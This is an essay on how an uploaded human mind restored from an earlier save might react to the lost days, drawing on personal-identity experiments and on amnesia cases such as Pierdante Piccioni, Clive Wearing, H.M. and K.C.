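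Williams thinks she couldn't use the information that there is no definite answer about whether the pain will be hers. If she knew that one of five people would be hurt, she could hope that it wouldn't be her, because it either would or wouldn't be. She can't picture a pain that is neither clearly hers nor clearly someone else's. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) revisits Williams's argument to resist the view that self-interested concern for the future requires physical continuity. If that view is wrong, an emulation couldn't dismiss her fear simply because the person who wakes will be running on different hardware.

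### Asking students about both stories

Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno (2010) tested whether ordinary people have conflicting intuitions. Students in an introductory philosophy class read about surgeons who move an injured patient's brain into a new body. In one ending, a scan finds the same memories as before, and in the other it finds none. The students rated from 0 to 9 how strongly they agreed that the person who woke up was the patient. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average was 5.95 when the memories survived and 4.09 when they didn't. Blok, Newman and Rips had found a much wider gap in 2005, when 33 psychology students rated the same two endings 7.3 and 2.7 on average.

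Nichols and Bruno adapted the captive's story by replacing the torturer with doctors. In their version, a patient has a lethal brain infection, and the only treatment will permanently eliminate the patient's thoughts, memories and personality traits. Several days later, the doctors give the patient a series of painful shots. Among students who had understood the story, 75% of those who imagined being the patient said they would feel the pain. When the patient was a man called Jerry, 72% said he would feel it. Williams had suspected that people answer differently about themselves than about others, but the difference here was not statistically significant.

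Students answered differently when the question was abstract. More than 70% mentioned memory, personality or something else psychological when asked what a future person would need to be the same person as them. More than 80% disagreed that someone could be the same person as them without any of their memories. Nichols and Bruno then showed students both the pain story and the abstract statement, pointed out the conflict, and asked which answer they were more inclined to keep. 64% preferred the answer that memories are necessary.

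That result doesn't help an operator who wants to reassure the Friday person, because the conflict arises only when somebody loses every memory, and the restored person would have all of hers up to Monday morning. So a student who thinks survival requires some memories should still expect to feel the pain after a rollback.

Nichols and Bruno also suggested a less interesting explanation for the 75%, which is that readers may say "me" because somebody will obviously feel the shots and the story mentions nobody else.

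### A larger test of the inconsistency

Latham and colleagues recruited 1,517 people in the United States for their first experiment and kept the 733 who answered the questions and passed two comprehension checks. Everyone imagined being a patient. Some read about a brain transplant meant to preserve their psychology, and others read about a treatment that would wipe it. The scenarios also varied in whether the procedure succeeded and whether painful injections followed, which made eight versions. In the failed versions, neither the patient's psychology nor their bodily continuity survived.

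In every version, most people said that they would survive or would feel the pain. When no injections followed the transplant, fewer people thought they had survived if it failed than if it succeeded. When injections followed, failure made no reliable difference in either story. Most participants therefore did not treat memory as essential in one story and dispensable in the other, which is the inconsistency that Williams had led Latham and colleagues to expect. Latham and colleagues point out that Nichols and Bruno's average of 4.09 was close to 4.5, the middle of the scale, so those students may have been divided too.

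The role of pain is harder to judge because people who read about injections answered a different question ("will you feel the pain?") from the others ("do you survive?"). More people said yes about the failed procedures when injections followed, but either the injections or the different question could have caused this.

For the second experiment, Latham and colleagues recruited another 2,311 people and kept 1,109 of them. They changed the stories in three ways to find out why so many people say they survive. The numbers of people in each row were calculated for this report.

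| Change to the stories | People | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stories specify whether a stream of consciousness connects the patient before and after | 375 | Most people still said yes, even when nothing connected them, and the share did not reliably change |
| The person who wakes has a separate name | 392 | The share saying yes fell reliably only after the failed wiping treatment |
| Scientists with no interest in the patient's survival replace the doctors | 342 | The share did not reliably change |

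An emulation would care most about the stream of consciousness, because a rollback breaks it. Telling participants about such a break did not reliably make them less likely to expect the pain. They may not have thought much about what "stream of consciousness" meant, although they had to pass a question about it.

The separate name let readers attribute the pain to someone else. When asked whether they were the named person, 62.5% of the 392 readers said yes and 147 (author's arithmetic) said no. These answers show what readers expected for themselves better than their answers about whether the named person would feel the pain, since a reader could believe the patient would feel it and still think of the patient as a stranger.

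Latham and colleagues conclude that most people think survival requires very little. People may believe in something like a soul, with no particular memories or character, that could continue through all these changes. Or they may use several ideas of survival at once: a minimal one, a psychological one for judging responsibility, and a bodily one for keeping track of people in daily life. In either case, most people would probably still expect to feel the pain themselves after losing their memories.

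The results of each experiment leave out more than half of the people recruited. Latham and colleagues say their exclusions were roughly comparable to those of Nichols and Bruno, who found that 33% and 44% of students in two groups misunderstood the pain story. Nichols and Bruno's results followed the same pattern with or without those students. Still, the people who remained in Latham and colleagues' experiments may have been unusually careful readers.

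### Anxiety about a root canal

People can agree that they will feel a pain without being afraid of it. In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues asked about anxiety directly. They had 132 people read a short text about research on young adults, which told half of them that people's core identity is likely to change radically around graduation and the other half that it stays remarkably stable. Everyone then imagined having a root canal in either a week or a year, and rated how anxious they would be about it now. The timing had a large effect on the ratings, but what people had read about identity had no detectable effect.

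Similar texts did affect other attitudes. Bartels and Urminsky had found that people were less willing to wait for a larger reward after reading that identity changes. In another experiment by Tierney and colleagues, with 182 people, those who read about change thought they would deserve less punishment if they had cheated on an exam a year earlier. Perhaps an emulation could likewise come to feel less responsible for what an earlier self did, yet remain just as afraid of future pain.

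Tierney and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how people imagine the future. A person remembers a childhood event as something that happened to her, even if her character has changed a lot since then. Imagining a future event seems to use some of the same mental processes, so she can picture herself in the dentist's chair without checking whether she will still have the same traits. An emulation with a faithfully copied brain would presumably imagine the painful test the same way.

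The experiment had only about 33 people in each group (author's arithmetic), so it could have missed a modest effect. A paragraph about graduation is also a much weaker influence than a real prospect of losing memories, because the people who read it had no reason to think they would forget anything.

### Pain that is already over

In all these cases the pain is still to come. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had an operation. The surgery is safe but very painful, and patients must be conscious for it, so the hospital then gives them a drug that makes them forget it. (Some real patients under sedation also forget procedures.) A nurse tells him that he is either a patient who suffered for ten hours yesterday or one who will suffer for one hour later today. While she checks, he hopes that he is the first patient, and he would be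 greatly relieved to learn that he is, although this would mean much more suffering in his life as a whole.

Philosophers call this preference a bias towards the future. Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton tested it in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* (2021) and found that people tend to prefer their own painful experiences to be in the past. This supports the direction of Parfit's preference, but someone who would rather have an hour of pain behind her than ahead of her might not accept ten hours of past pain to avoid one hour of future pain.

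Latham, Miller, Tarsney and Tierney report in two further papers that the bias probably doesn't come from a belief that time really passes, or from a feeling that it does. So an emulation who stopped thinking of time as flowing after many pauses and restorations might still prefer her pain to be over.

Whether the painful test comes before or after the rollback should therefore matter to the restored person, but much less to the Friday person. If the operator restores Monday's save first, the Friday person dreads the pain and the restored person feels it. If he runs the test first, the Friday person both dreads and feels the pain, and the restored person only hears about it. Knowing that the memory will be erased should not calm the Friday person in either case. The restored person should be less troubled in the second case, provided she believes the test is over.

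She may have trouble believing that. An operator who has hurt her once and erased the memory could do it again, and she couldn't tell from memory how many times he already had. Parfit's patient can relax once the nurse returns, because each patient has only one operation. The restored person might dread another test as soon as she learns about the last one, and demand a record the operator can't alter.

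She might also be relieved for herself but furious on behalf of the Friday person. Parfit thought people don't feel the same relief when the past suffering was a loved one's. If the restored person thinks of the Friday person as a separate woman who shared her life until Monday, she may care more about the pain than if she regards it as her own. But Greene and colleagues didn't find the sharp contrast philosophers had assumed between people's own pains and other people's, so this is less certain than Parfit made it sound.

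### How far the answers can be trusted

Meier (2022) argues in *Can Thought Experiments Solve Problems of Personal Identity?* that imagined cases are very distant from the actual world and have been conspicuously bad at settling disagreements. Latham and colleagues answer one such worry, since they found no sign that a particular bias was distorting people's judgements. But readers can agree about who feels the pain and still be wrong. As with the stories about Derek, their agreement also can't show how frightened any of them would be.

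This matters less for the prediction of dread. The Friday person only has to believe that the test will hurt her, and most people seem to believe this even about patients who have lost far more than she would. It is harder to tell how the restored person would feel about pain she has forgotten. In the experiments on bias towards the future, people choose when a pain happens, but someone who would much rather have had the pain yesterday may still be badly shaken to learn that it happened.

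## Patients who woke with years missing

Someone restored after a rollback would wake to learn that the date was later than they expected. People with retrograde amnesia have been through something similar. Much of what we know about their reactions comes from interviews and memoirs, and an Italian doctor has given one of the fullest accounts.

### Pierdante Piccioni's missing twelve years

On 31 May 2013, Pierdante Piccioni crashed his car on the way to Lodi, where he ran the hospital's emergency department. He was in a coma for two to eight hours, depending on the report, and woke with no memory of the previous eleven years and seven months. According to Famiglia Cristiana's *Doc, la storia vera di Pierdante Piccioni*, he was convinced that it was 25 October 2001 and that he had just taken his eight-year-old son to school with pastries for a birthday party.

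His colleagues had aged, and his wife had wrinkles and a different hair colour. He remembered his sons as young boys, but now they were men with beards. News Ghana's *Italian Doctor Who Woke Up From Coma Re-adapting Steadily* quotes his interview with La Repubblica, in which he recalled looking in the bathroom mirror after two days and wondering, "who is that old man?" In another interview, which Blitz Quotidiano reprinted, he said he nearly fainted at the mirror and felt like running away.

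He asked why his parents hadn't come to visit, and learned that his mother had died three years before the crash. He had presumably mourned her then, but he had lost those memories too and had to mourn her again.

His wife remained the person he could rely on, although he had forgotten her serious illness and how hard he had worked to save her, taking her to the other side of the world for treatment. His relationship with his sons was much harder, as they treated him almost as an equal and he remembered nothing of raising them as teenagers. Rebuilding it took years, with angry outbursts and long silences.

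His family showed him photographs, films and football matches from the missing years and took him back to places he had forgotten. He learned a great deal, but came to think that nobody else could give him back what he had felt at the time. He told La Repubblica he still had a vain hope that his memories were "only encrypted" and that he would find the password. OglioPoNews' *Dal coma alla serie Doc* (2026) reports that his memories had not returned by June 2026, when he told his story to a Rotary club.

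Piccioni also went through some 60,000 emails on his old computer to find out who he had been. The man who wrote them was capable and efficient, but rather bad-tempered with patients and staff. Piccioni didn't like him much, and the man seemed like a stranger to him. Someone restored from a save many years old could feel the same on reading her own later messages. This would be less likely after a four-day rollback, though a woman who had quarrelled with a colleague during those days might be embarrassed by what she had written.

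The hospital's medical director suggested that Piccioni retire on a disability pension. He refused, although he had forgotten twelve years of medicine and didn't remember heading a department. The hospital put him in a small office in the training department while he studied to catch up. In 2015 he became head of the emergency department at nearby Codogno.

He had bouts of depression, and his doctors treated him for post-traumatic stress. He found that keeping a diary helped. People who knew him before the crash tell him that he is now much kinder to patients, and his staff joke that they would have hit him on the head years ago if they had known. His distress was severe, but he recovered enough to value some of what had changed. He also protected himself by fighting over what would happen next, as a restored person might.

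### What shocks people on waking

Greg Harvey woke one morning in August 2017 believing it was 2005, and panicked because he thought he would be late for university. Then he noticed that tiles had replaced the carpets and that the furniture was different, and he asked where his children were. He remembered them as six and eight, but they had grown up and moved out. He told The Fiji Times that he nearly fainted when his wife said what year it was. An uploaded woman restored to Monday at 9:00 might likewise worry first about that morning's meeting, until somebody told her that it had taken place four days earlier.

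Luciano D'Adamo's shock was greater because his body had changed so much. Euronews' *39 عاما من الذكريات الضائعة* (2024) describes how he woke in a Rome hospital in 2019, after a traffic accident, thinking that he was 24 and that it was 1980. He was 63. A woman he didn't know called him by his first name, and a man older than 24 said he was D'Adamo's son. D'Adamo screamed when he saw a grey-haired man in the mirror. Seeing how much he had aged also helped persuade him that the doctors were right.

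An emulation would not have this shock or this proof. Her simulated face would look as it did when the operator saved her, and her virtual office could look the same too. An operator who also controlled her clock and messages might be able to hide a rollback from her completely. She would then feel no distress about it, but would probably be furious if she found out later.

Like Piccioni, D'Adamo asked for his mother. The magazine GOOD reports that he asked a nurse if he could speak to her, and learned that she had died long before. The illustrator Lonni Sue Johnson had been very close to her father and was astonished to hear that he was dead. He had died twenty years earlier. National Geographic quotes her asking, "Why didn't I know that?" She was upset partly because she hadn't known.

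The restored person could also find that somebody had died, but probably not after a rollback of only four days and eight hours. Piccioni's gap was about 980 times as long, so if a relative died at a random moment within a gap like his, the chance that it happened during any particular stretch as long as the rollback would be about 1 in 980 (author's arithmetic). She is more likely to learn about an argument, a decision or a new friend. The other person would remember the argument or friendship and she wouldn't, which is a small version of Piccioni's trouble with his sons.

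Patients also have to decide whether to believe what they hear. In 2015, Anthony Hewson, who had injured his head while cycling, told his doctors several times that it was 1983 and that Margaret Thatcher was prime minister. He told the brain-injury charity Headway that he wondered why doctors kept asking something they must already know, and whether it was a trick, which was a sensible suspicion given what he remembered.

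A young woman called Bethany didn't believe her parents when they told her she could play the piano, and she refused even to try (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2010). One day, while talking to her mother, she rested her hands on the keyboard and found herself playing Beethoven's "Für Elise". She understood only then that she had had a life before.

Bethany could get this proof because amnesia often spares skills. Piccioni, too, kept the medicine he had learned up to 2001, and said studying seemed to come more easily than before the crash. A rollback would erase recent skills as well. If the Friday person had learned a piano piece on Tuesday, the restored person would not have that skill, and she would have to rely on evidence outside her own mind.

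That could leave her very dependent on other people. The American writer David Stuart MacLean lost his memory in India after a bad reaction to an anti-malaria drug. The local police took him for a heroin user, and his mind invented a new identity for him. In RNZ's *The Answer to the Riddle is Me*, he describes amnesia as putting whoever happens to walk by "in charge of your memory". The restored person would need to trust other people's accounts of only four days, but the first person she met might well be the operator who had erased those days.

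### When the shock is forgotten too

Some patients forget the bad news almost as soon as they hear it. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described one, Jimmie G., in "The Lost Mariner", an essay in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). Jimmie was a 49-year-old former sailor whose years of heavy drinking had damaged his memory. In 1975 he believed he was 19 and the year was 1945. When Sacks handed him a mirror, Jimmie turned pale, gripped his chair and asked whether he was having a nightmare or going mad. Sacks immediately regretted showing him the mirror and led him to the window to watch children playing baseball. A couple of minutes later Jimmie had forgotten the mirror and greeted Sacks as a stranger.

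An operator could do something similar on purpose. If a restored emulation panicked at the news, he could restore Monday's save and tell her more gently, repeating this until she stayed calm. Each failed attempt would have frightened somebody, just as the mirror frightened Jimmie, but only the operator would remember it. Visitors who met only the last version might conclude that people don't mind being rolled back.

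Doctors see a shorter form of this in transient global amnesia, a sudden attack during which a person can't retain anything new. Giordano Cecchetti, a neurologist at the San Raffaele hospital in Milan, told Anostini in *Si può davvero dimenticare il proprio passato* that the attacks last less than 24 hours and end on their own. Patients still know who they are and who their family is. They are usually very worried because they don't understand what is happening, and they keep asking the same questions because they immediately forget each answer.

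Cecchetti was describing patients he sees in the emergency department, and gave no measurements of anxiety. People who stay calm during an attack may be less likely to go there. Still, his explanation suggests that the restored person would have an easier time. She might be just as puzzled for the first minute, but she would remember the answer to her question once somebody gave it.

Three patients at Toulouse University Hospital, all with severe amnesia from autoimmune disease, described how it feels to forget every explanation of what has happened. In *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, one says he seems to have just woken from a three-minute nap, and that he feels lost and can't believe what is happening to him. Another compares the feeling to coming round from a sleeping cure. These feelings seemed to come in brief moments of puzzlement during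 the interviews. A restored emulation would presumably have one such moment, then form new memories as usual.

An upload would wake with time missing every day if the operator kept restoring the same save, as an employer in Hanson's economy might do with a well-rested surgeon. The nearest human case is a British man known as WO, whom Gerald Burgess and Bhanu Chadalavada described in 2015. He had root-canal treatment under local anaesthetic in 2005, and since then he has been unable to keep new memories for more than about 90 minutes. Each morning he wakes believing it is the day of the appointment, and learns from notes what has happened since. According to Live Science's *Forget Me Not*, he appears to form memories normally but fail to consolidate them, a process that strengthens the connections between brain cells so that memories last.

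Nikki Pegram, from Northamptonshire, fainted and hit her head after a doctor's appointment on 15 October 2014. The website Broadly reported about a year later that she still woke every day believing it was that date. Her partner gave her a diary to read each morning. Such notes make life manageable, but the amount to read grows. A patient who has to accept the loss of one day on the first morning after an accident has to accept the loss of ten years a decade later, with no more practice. An emulation restored from the same save for years would face the same problem, except that its body would not have aged.

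A third patient, FL, reported after a car accident that she remembered each day normally until she slept, and had forgotten it by the next morning. In 2010 Christine Smith, Larry Squire and colleagues tested her by secretly mixing things she had seen the day before with things she had seen that day. She remembered many of the older items as long as she thought they were from the same day. Smith and colleagues didn't think she was faking, because healthy people who pretended to have her condition performed differently. They suspected that a popular film's portrayal of amnesia had influenced her. FL may well have been as distressed as someone whose memories had really gone, but hers were still in her brain. After a rollback, the restored person would have no memories of the missing days for a test to recover.

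### Shorter gaps, warnings and records

Losing a little time after a blow to the head is common and rarely leads to a news story or a memoir. Famiglia Cristiana reports that about 150,000 people a year wake from a concussion missing a few minutes, and that four or five hundred lose more than seven days. For every patient who loses more than a week, at least 300 lose only minutes (author's arithmetic).

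The actor Harrison Ford lost about as much time as the restored person would. After he crashed a vintage plane in March 2015, he remembered an air traffic controller suggesting how to land, then nothing until he woke in hospital five days later. That October he talked about it on Jimmy Kimmel's television show. We can't tell how he felt in private, but a man who had lost his children's entire adolescence would probably have found it harder to turn the story into entertainment.

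At the other extreme, patients who have lost almost all their memories differ widely in how they react. Scott Bolzan slipped, hit his head and lost his memory of all 46 years of his life. He no longer knew what the word "wife" meant. In his memoir, quoted by Good Morning America, he says that his "well of darkness seemed bottomless" and that he feared he would never be normal again. Richard Bandy says in MPR News' *In 'Wondering Who You Are,' a man wakes up* (2015) that he doesn't really remember how he used to be and has no real interest in going back. He thinks he "sort of imprinted" on his wife as the first person he saw.

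Perhaps Bandy is calmer because he doesn't remember his earlier life well enough to miss it, whereas Piccioni remembered two small boys and could compare them with the men at his bedside. But Bolzan couldn't remember his earlier life either, and he was in despair. He could see his wife worrying beside his bed, and so could tell that he had lost something important. Their injuries may also have affected their moods differently. For rollbacks, gaps of between five days and twelve years matter most, and within that range a longer gap probably does make things worse, because more people will have died, grown up or changed their minds.

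None of these patients had any warning that they might wake in a different year. An emulation who had agreed to regular saves would know at every save that her next experience might come days or years later. She could make a habit of asking the date before anything else. If the date was later than she expected, she would already have an explanation that didn't involve a trick. This should reduce her confusion, but it would do less for her grief. Piccioni would still have had to mourn his mother, even with careful preparation.

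She could also leave better records than Piccioni had. He wrote his emails for other people, not knowing he would one day need them to find out who he was. The Friday person knows who will read her message and what that reader remembers. She could explain why she made a decision on Wednesday and how she felt about it, although her reader would learn about the feeling without having it. If the Friday person hated being rolled back, a good record could make the restored person more upset, because she might otherwise have assumed that her missing days were quiet.

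She could guard against forged messages by choosing a secret phrase before Monday's save and believing a message from Friday only if it contained the phrase. This would stop a colleague from fooling her, but an operator could start a spare copy from Monday's file and might persuade that copy to reveal the phrase.

### An intact mind and someone to blame

The injuries account for some of the patients' distress. Piccioni woke with weakness down the right side of his body, and a brain scan six months later showed scars. Bethany had constant headaches, and on some nights the pain was so bad that she raged "like a madwoman". Anyone might become angry or depressed in those conditions, even with every memory intact. A restored emulation would have no injury, so she would probably feel less distress than the worst of these reports describe.

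A few people lose years of memory without any visible brain damage. *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* describes a 27-year-old Japanese businessman who woke one morning not knowing who or where he was. Most of his memories came back after about two days, but he was still missing the previous four and a half years when doctors saw him a month later. His scans, attention, language and ability to learn were all normal. He looks like a better match for the restored person than Piccioni does. But he had been overworked and worried about his approaching marriage, and Cecchetti says that such forgetting may be a defence against something the person finds unbearable. A patient like this may be partly relieved to have forgotten, unlike someone rolled back for an operator's convenience.

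Diagnoses in popular reports may also be unreliable. Naomi Jacobs went to bed in Manchester in 2008 as a 32-year-old mother and woke believing that she was 15. According to Vice, doctors eventually told her that she had experienced transient global amnesia. That doesn't fit Cecchetti's description, since his patients still recognize their families and she had forgotten her ten-year-old son. Anostini interviewed Cecchetti because a Swedish man living at Naples airport had claimed to remember nothing of his past, but by the time her article appeared, the man's story had begun to look false.

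The cases people hear about are also unusual because somebody chose to tell them. Editors prefer dramatic reactions, such as a man screaming at the mirror, so published stories probably make distress look more common than it is. But they may also leave out patients who never recovered well enough to give an interview. Piccioni has told his story many times since 2013. He has written six books, and his experience inspired an Italian television drama that has been shown in a hundred countries. By now he may remember his retellings better than his time in the hospital. He also helps a group of people who have been through the same thing and says such support is indispensable, but the first emulation to be rolled back would have no such group to join.

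Piccioni had nobody else to blame for his lost years, because no other car was involved in the crash. When the Rotary club asked whether his faith had helped him, he said that it had, but that he was tempted to see what had happened as a kind of revenge by God, which his priest prefers to call justice. The restored person could blame the operator. She could ask for his name and his reasons, and find out whether he had asked the Friday person first.

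## H.M., K.C. and Clive Wearing: living without new memories

Piccioni lost years of memories once and has formed new ones since. An operator could instead return an emulation to the same save over and over, so that she never kept a new memory. The closest human cases are people with severe anterograde amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories after an injury or illness. Of the three best-known patients, two were mostly calm, and the third spent years in terror and despair.

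### Two calm patients

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. until he died in 2008, had severe epilepsy. In 1953 a surgeon tried to stop his seizures by removing tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes. The tissue included both amygdalae, which play a large part in fear and other emotions, and most of each hippocampus. Nobody knew yet that the brain needs the hippocampus to form new memories of events. The operation partly controlled the epilepsy, but Molaison could no longer keep new memories and had lost many old ones. Sacks (2007), in *The Abyss*, notes that Molaison kept his old skills and could master new ones, though he never remembered practising.

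Suzanne Corkin, who studied Molaison for decades, found him generally placid. He often told researchers that his state was "like waking from a dream". This resembles the reports of the Toulouse patients who felt that they had just woken from a nap, but *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* leaves open whether he felt the same sudden awakening or was repeating a stock phrase. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* treats this answer as a sign that he couldn't picture his own future.

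Kent Cochrane, a Canadian known as K.C., injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he lost nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides and had damage to many other areas, including the amygdala, more on the left than on the right. His intelligence and language were normal. He still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident and could slowly learn new ones. But he had no episodic memory of any part of his life, meaning he couldn't recall events as his own past experiences. Shayna Rosenbaum and Endel Tulving, two of the psychologists who studied him, found that he couldn't imagine events in his own future either.

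Researchers describe Cochrane as polite, friendly and rather tranquil. Before the accident, by his own account and other people's, he was an extrovert who loved thrills. The accident left him amnesic but also injured large parts of his brain, so nobody can tell whether he became calm because of the amnesia or the wider injury.

### Clive Wearing's diary

Clive Wearing was an eminent English musician in his mid-forties when a herpes infection reached his brain in March 1985. Afterwards he could hold new memories for only a few seconds, and he had lost most of his memories from before the infection. His wife, Deborah, once found him covering and uncovering a chocolate in his palm. He could feel that it hadn't moved, but each time he uncovered it, he thought it was a new one.

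Every few minutes, Wearing believed he had just become conscious for the first time, and he began recording this in a diary. One afternoon he wrote that he was properly awake at 2:10, finally awake at 2:14 and completely awake at 2:35. He crossed out or contradicted the earlier entries because he did not remember being awake when he wrote them. The diary grew to hundreds of nearly identical pages. His wife, Deborah, said in a 1986 documentary that he was in "a never-ending agony".

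Sacks writes that within months Wearing went from confusion to desperation and then to deep depression. He lived in a psychiatric unit for six and a half years without ever recognizing his room. Deborah's trip home after a visit took ten or fifteen minutes, and she would arrive to find several messages from him on her answering machine, saying it had been ages and begging her to come. In 1990 he asked a psychologist to imagine "one night five years long", and said he had concluded that he was dead.

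Wearing compared being amnesic to being dead, which seems to go against Hanson's suggestion that copies could treat an ending as mere forgetting. But in the diary entries Sacks quotes, Wearing is upset because he thinks he has been unconscious until now. He doesn't write that he is about to forget the present moment, and he could hardly have held that thought long enough to dread it, whereas the Friday person would have had days to think about what was coming.

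### Why their reactions differed

Molaison had lost both amygdalae and Cochrane's were damaged, so perhaps neither could feel much fear. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* describes two patients who make this explanation less convincing. Both had badly impaired memories after losing oxygen to the brain, and their scans showed damage to the hippocampus but none to the amygdala. Sixteen and eleven years after falling ill, they had low scores of 9 and 0 out of 63 on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. People can apparently live with severe amnesia for years without becoming depressed, even with the amygdala intact. However, the questionnaire asks how someone has felt over recent days, and these patients may have been able to report only how they felt at the time.

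Damage near the amygdala doesn't always make people calm. All three Toulouse patients had inflammation in that area on both sides of the brain, and the third remained markedly anxious. But inflammation may have very different effects from surgical removal.

Wearing probably had more extensive brain damage than the calmer patients. Sacks suspected that Wearing's frontal lobes were injured, partly because he joked compulsively. The neuroscientist Larry Squire told Sacks that damage to the frontal lobes, the outer temporal lobes or the base of the forebrain might explain why Wearing was so much worse than Molaison, and warned against treating amnesia as a single condition like measles. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* suggests that the repeated awakenings come from sudden damage, on both sides of the brain, to a network wider than the hippocampus.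 Patients with Alzheimer's disease, whose memories fail gradually, don't usually report these awakenings. The article calls its explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only a handful of cases.

A patient's insight into his condition matters too. Sacks describes another man with profound amnesia who filled every gap in his memory with invention. Within a few minutes he would take Sacks for a friend, a customer in his delicatessen and a kosher butcher. He believed nothing was wrong. Sacks's private papers show that he embellished or invented parts of *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*, so his unsupported anecdotes call for caution. Films, the diary and Deborah's memoir also document Wearing's case.

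Wearing's surroundings also made a difference. Seven years after he fell ill, he moved to a small country house for people with brain injuries, where the staff came to know him and he stopped taking most of his heavy tranquillizers. He became calmer and sometimes jolly, though he still had angry outbursts and spent most of his time alone. By the time Sacks met him in 2005, he was talkative and funny, though his memory had hardly improved in the twenty years since he fell ill.

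Even then, he could fall back into despair. When he lost sight of Deborah in a supermarket, he cried out that he had never seen a human being before and that it was like death. His carers called these outbursts his "deads" and counted them to judge his state of mind.

### Feelings that last longer than memories

When Wearing had an outburst, Deborah would distract him, and Sacks thought that no mood lingered. Experiments suggest that other patients still feel upset after they have forgotten why.

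Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, tested five patients with severe amnesia after damage to both hippocampi. The patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film scenes, including a funeral, on one day and funny scenes on another. They cried and laughed at the right times. Five to ten minutes after each set of films, the researchers tested their memory. A healthy person recalls about 30 details, but one patient recalled none. The patients also rated their emotions before the films and at intervals for up to half an hour afterwards.

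The patients still felt the emotions, and their sadness tended to last longer than their happiness. Healthy people's feelings faded during the half-hour, but the sadness of two patients did not. The University of Iowa said in Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010) that this challenges the popular idea that erasing a painful memory can end the suffering.

Alzheimer's disease often damages the hippocampus early, so two members of the team repeated the experiment with a larger group. *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) compared 17 Alzheimer's patients with 17 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients remembered much less about the films but stayed sad for more than 30 minutes. Discover reports that all four patients who recalled no details were still sad after the memory test, and that three were still sad half an hour after the film.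 Patients who remembered less tended to stay sad for longer.

One possible reason is that a healthy viewer can remind herself that she was only watching a film, while a patient who has forgotten the film has no such explanation for her feelings. Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues suggest that people start searching for a cause when they feel an emotion they can't account for, especially an unpleasant one.

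Anger and fear matter at least as much as sadness in predicting how an emulation would react. *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* tested both in 20 patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder linked to a lack of vitamin B1, and 20 healthy people. They listened to four stories, one each to produce anger, fear, sadness and happiness. Thirty minutes later, the patients had forgotten most of the stories, but their emotions were as strong as those of the healthy listeners. How much a person remembered was unrelated to how strongly they felt.

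These experiments are small and followed mild emotions for only about half an hour. The Swiss doctor Édouard Claparède reported a different kind of trace in a severely amnesic woman, who learned to avoid a danger she didn't remember. He hid a pin in his hand and pricked her as they shook hands. Later she refused to shake his hand. When he asked why, she could give only a general reason, that people sometimes hide pins in their hands.

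### What a reset would leave behind

A full rollback would leave no such feeling or lesson. The patients' injuries stopped them from forming a memory of the event, but other parts of their brains still reacted to it. Restoring Monday's save would undo an emulation's moods, simulated stress hormones and newly learned fears along with her memories. Even if the Friday person were sobbing at 17:00, the restored person would wake in the mood she was in on Monday at 9:00.

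This assumes that the save includes her simulated body. If the operator restored her brain but left the body running, she might wake with her heart pounding and wonder what had frightened her. The timing of the save would also matter. If she was anxious on Monday at 9:00, she would wake anxious after every reset.

An operator who had hurt an emulation might prefer a partial edit that erased only her memory of the event, so that she kept her new skills. If the edit left her learned fear in place, she would be in the position of Claparède's patient. She might avoid the operator without knowing why, or settle on the wrong reason. Her unease could at least protect her, since it would be the only sign in her mind that he had hurt her.

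The patients could also get used to their condition in a way that a reset emulation couldn't. Deborah Wearing thinks repetition has slightly dulled the pain behind her husband's outbursts. Over the years he learned his way around the house and where to find the coffee cups, although he couldn't have said where they were. These changes must have left traces in his brain, and a full rollback would erase any such traces in an emulation. For the same reason, a reset emulation couldn't sink gradually into depression, as Clive Wearing did in his first years.

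### Knowing oneself and caring about the future

Amnesic patients usually still know who they are. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain damage studies, says that people with damage to both hippocampi remember facts such as their address and the name of their school, but lack a clear picture of any particular moment in their lives.

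They can also describe their own personalities. In 1996 Stanley Klein, Judith Loftus and John Kihlstrom reported on a student, W.J., who had hit her head and forgotten her first months at university. She rated her own personality while she was amnesic and again after her memories returned, and the ratings largely agreed. They matched her personality at university better than her personality at school. Tulving found something similar with Cochrane, whose description of himself matched his mother's description of the quieter man he had become.

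So W.J. had forgotten the events that changed her but still knew how she had changed. After a rollback, an emulation would lose the change as well as the memory. If an emulation became more confident during the week and was then rolled back to Monday, she would be as shy as she was that day and would describe herself as shy. She would feel entirely like herself, and her friends might notice the difference before she did.

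Cochrane couldn't picture himself doing anything tomorrow, but Carl Craver and colleagues found in 2014 that he could reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions. They argued that people like him are not confined to the present. Cochrane could presumably have understood that an operation next week would hurt and that refusing it might be worse.

A person can understand this without dreading it. Dread may depend on picturing the event, as Tierney and colleagues suggested, and a reset emulation could still do that, although Cochrane could not. If she learned on Tuesday that the operator would restore Monday's save again on Friday, she could picture the moment and fear it for three days. Molaison's calm about tomorrow is therefore poor evidence that she would be calm.

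### Calm patients and resentful emulations

Even amnesia without brain damage may come with blunted emotions. *Undifferentiation of Somatic Responses to Emotions in a Case of Functional Amnesia* (Tramoni, Khalfa and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had lost old memories without any injury or history of psychiatric illness, and who complained of feeling very little. The researchers showed the patient peaceful and frightening videos and measured sweating and facial muscle activity. The patient's bodily responses did not differ between the two. Doctors have often reported such flattening in this kind of amnesia, but nobody knows the mechanism. Losing memories might blunt emotion, or something else might cause both.

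Even if losing memories were enough to blunt emotion, resets probably wouldn't make an emulation calmer than she was when the operator first saved her. She would keep all her memories up to Monday.

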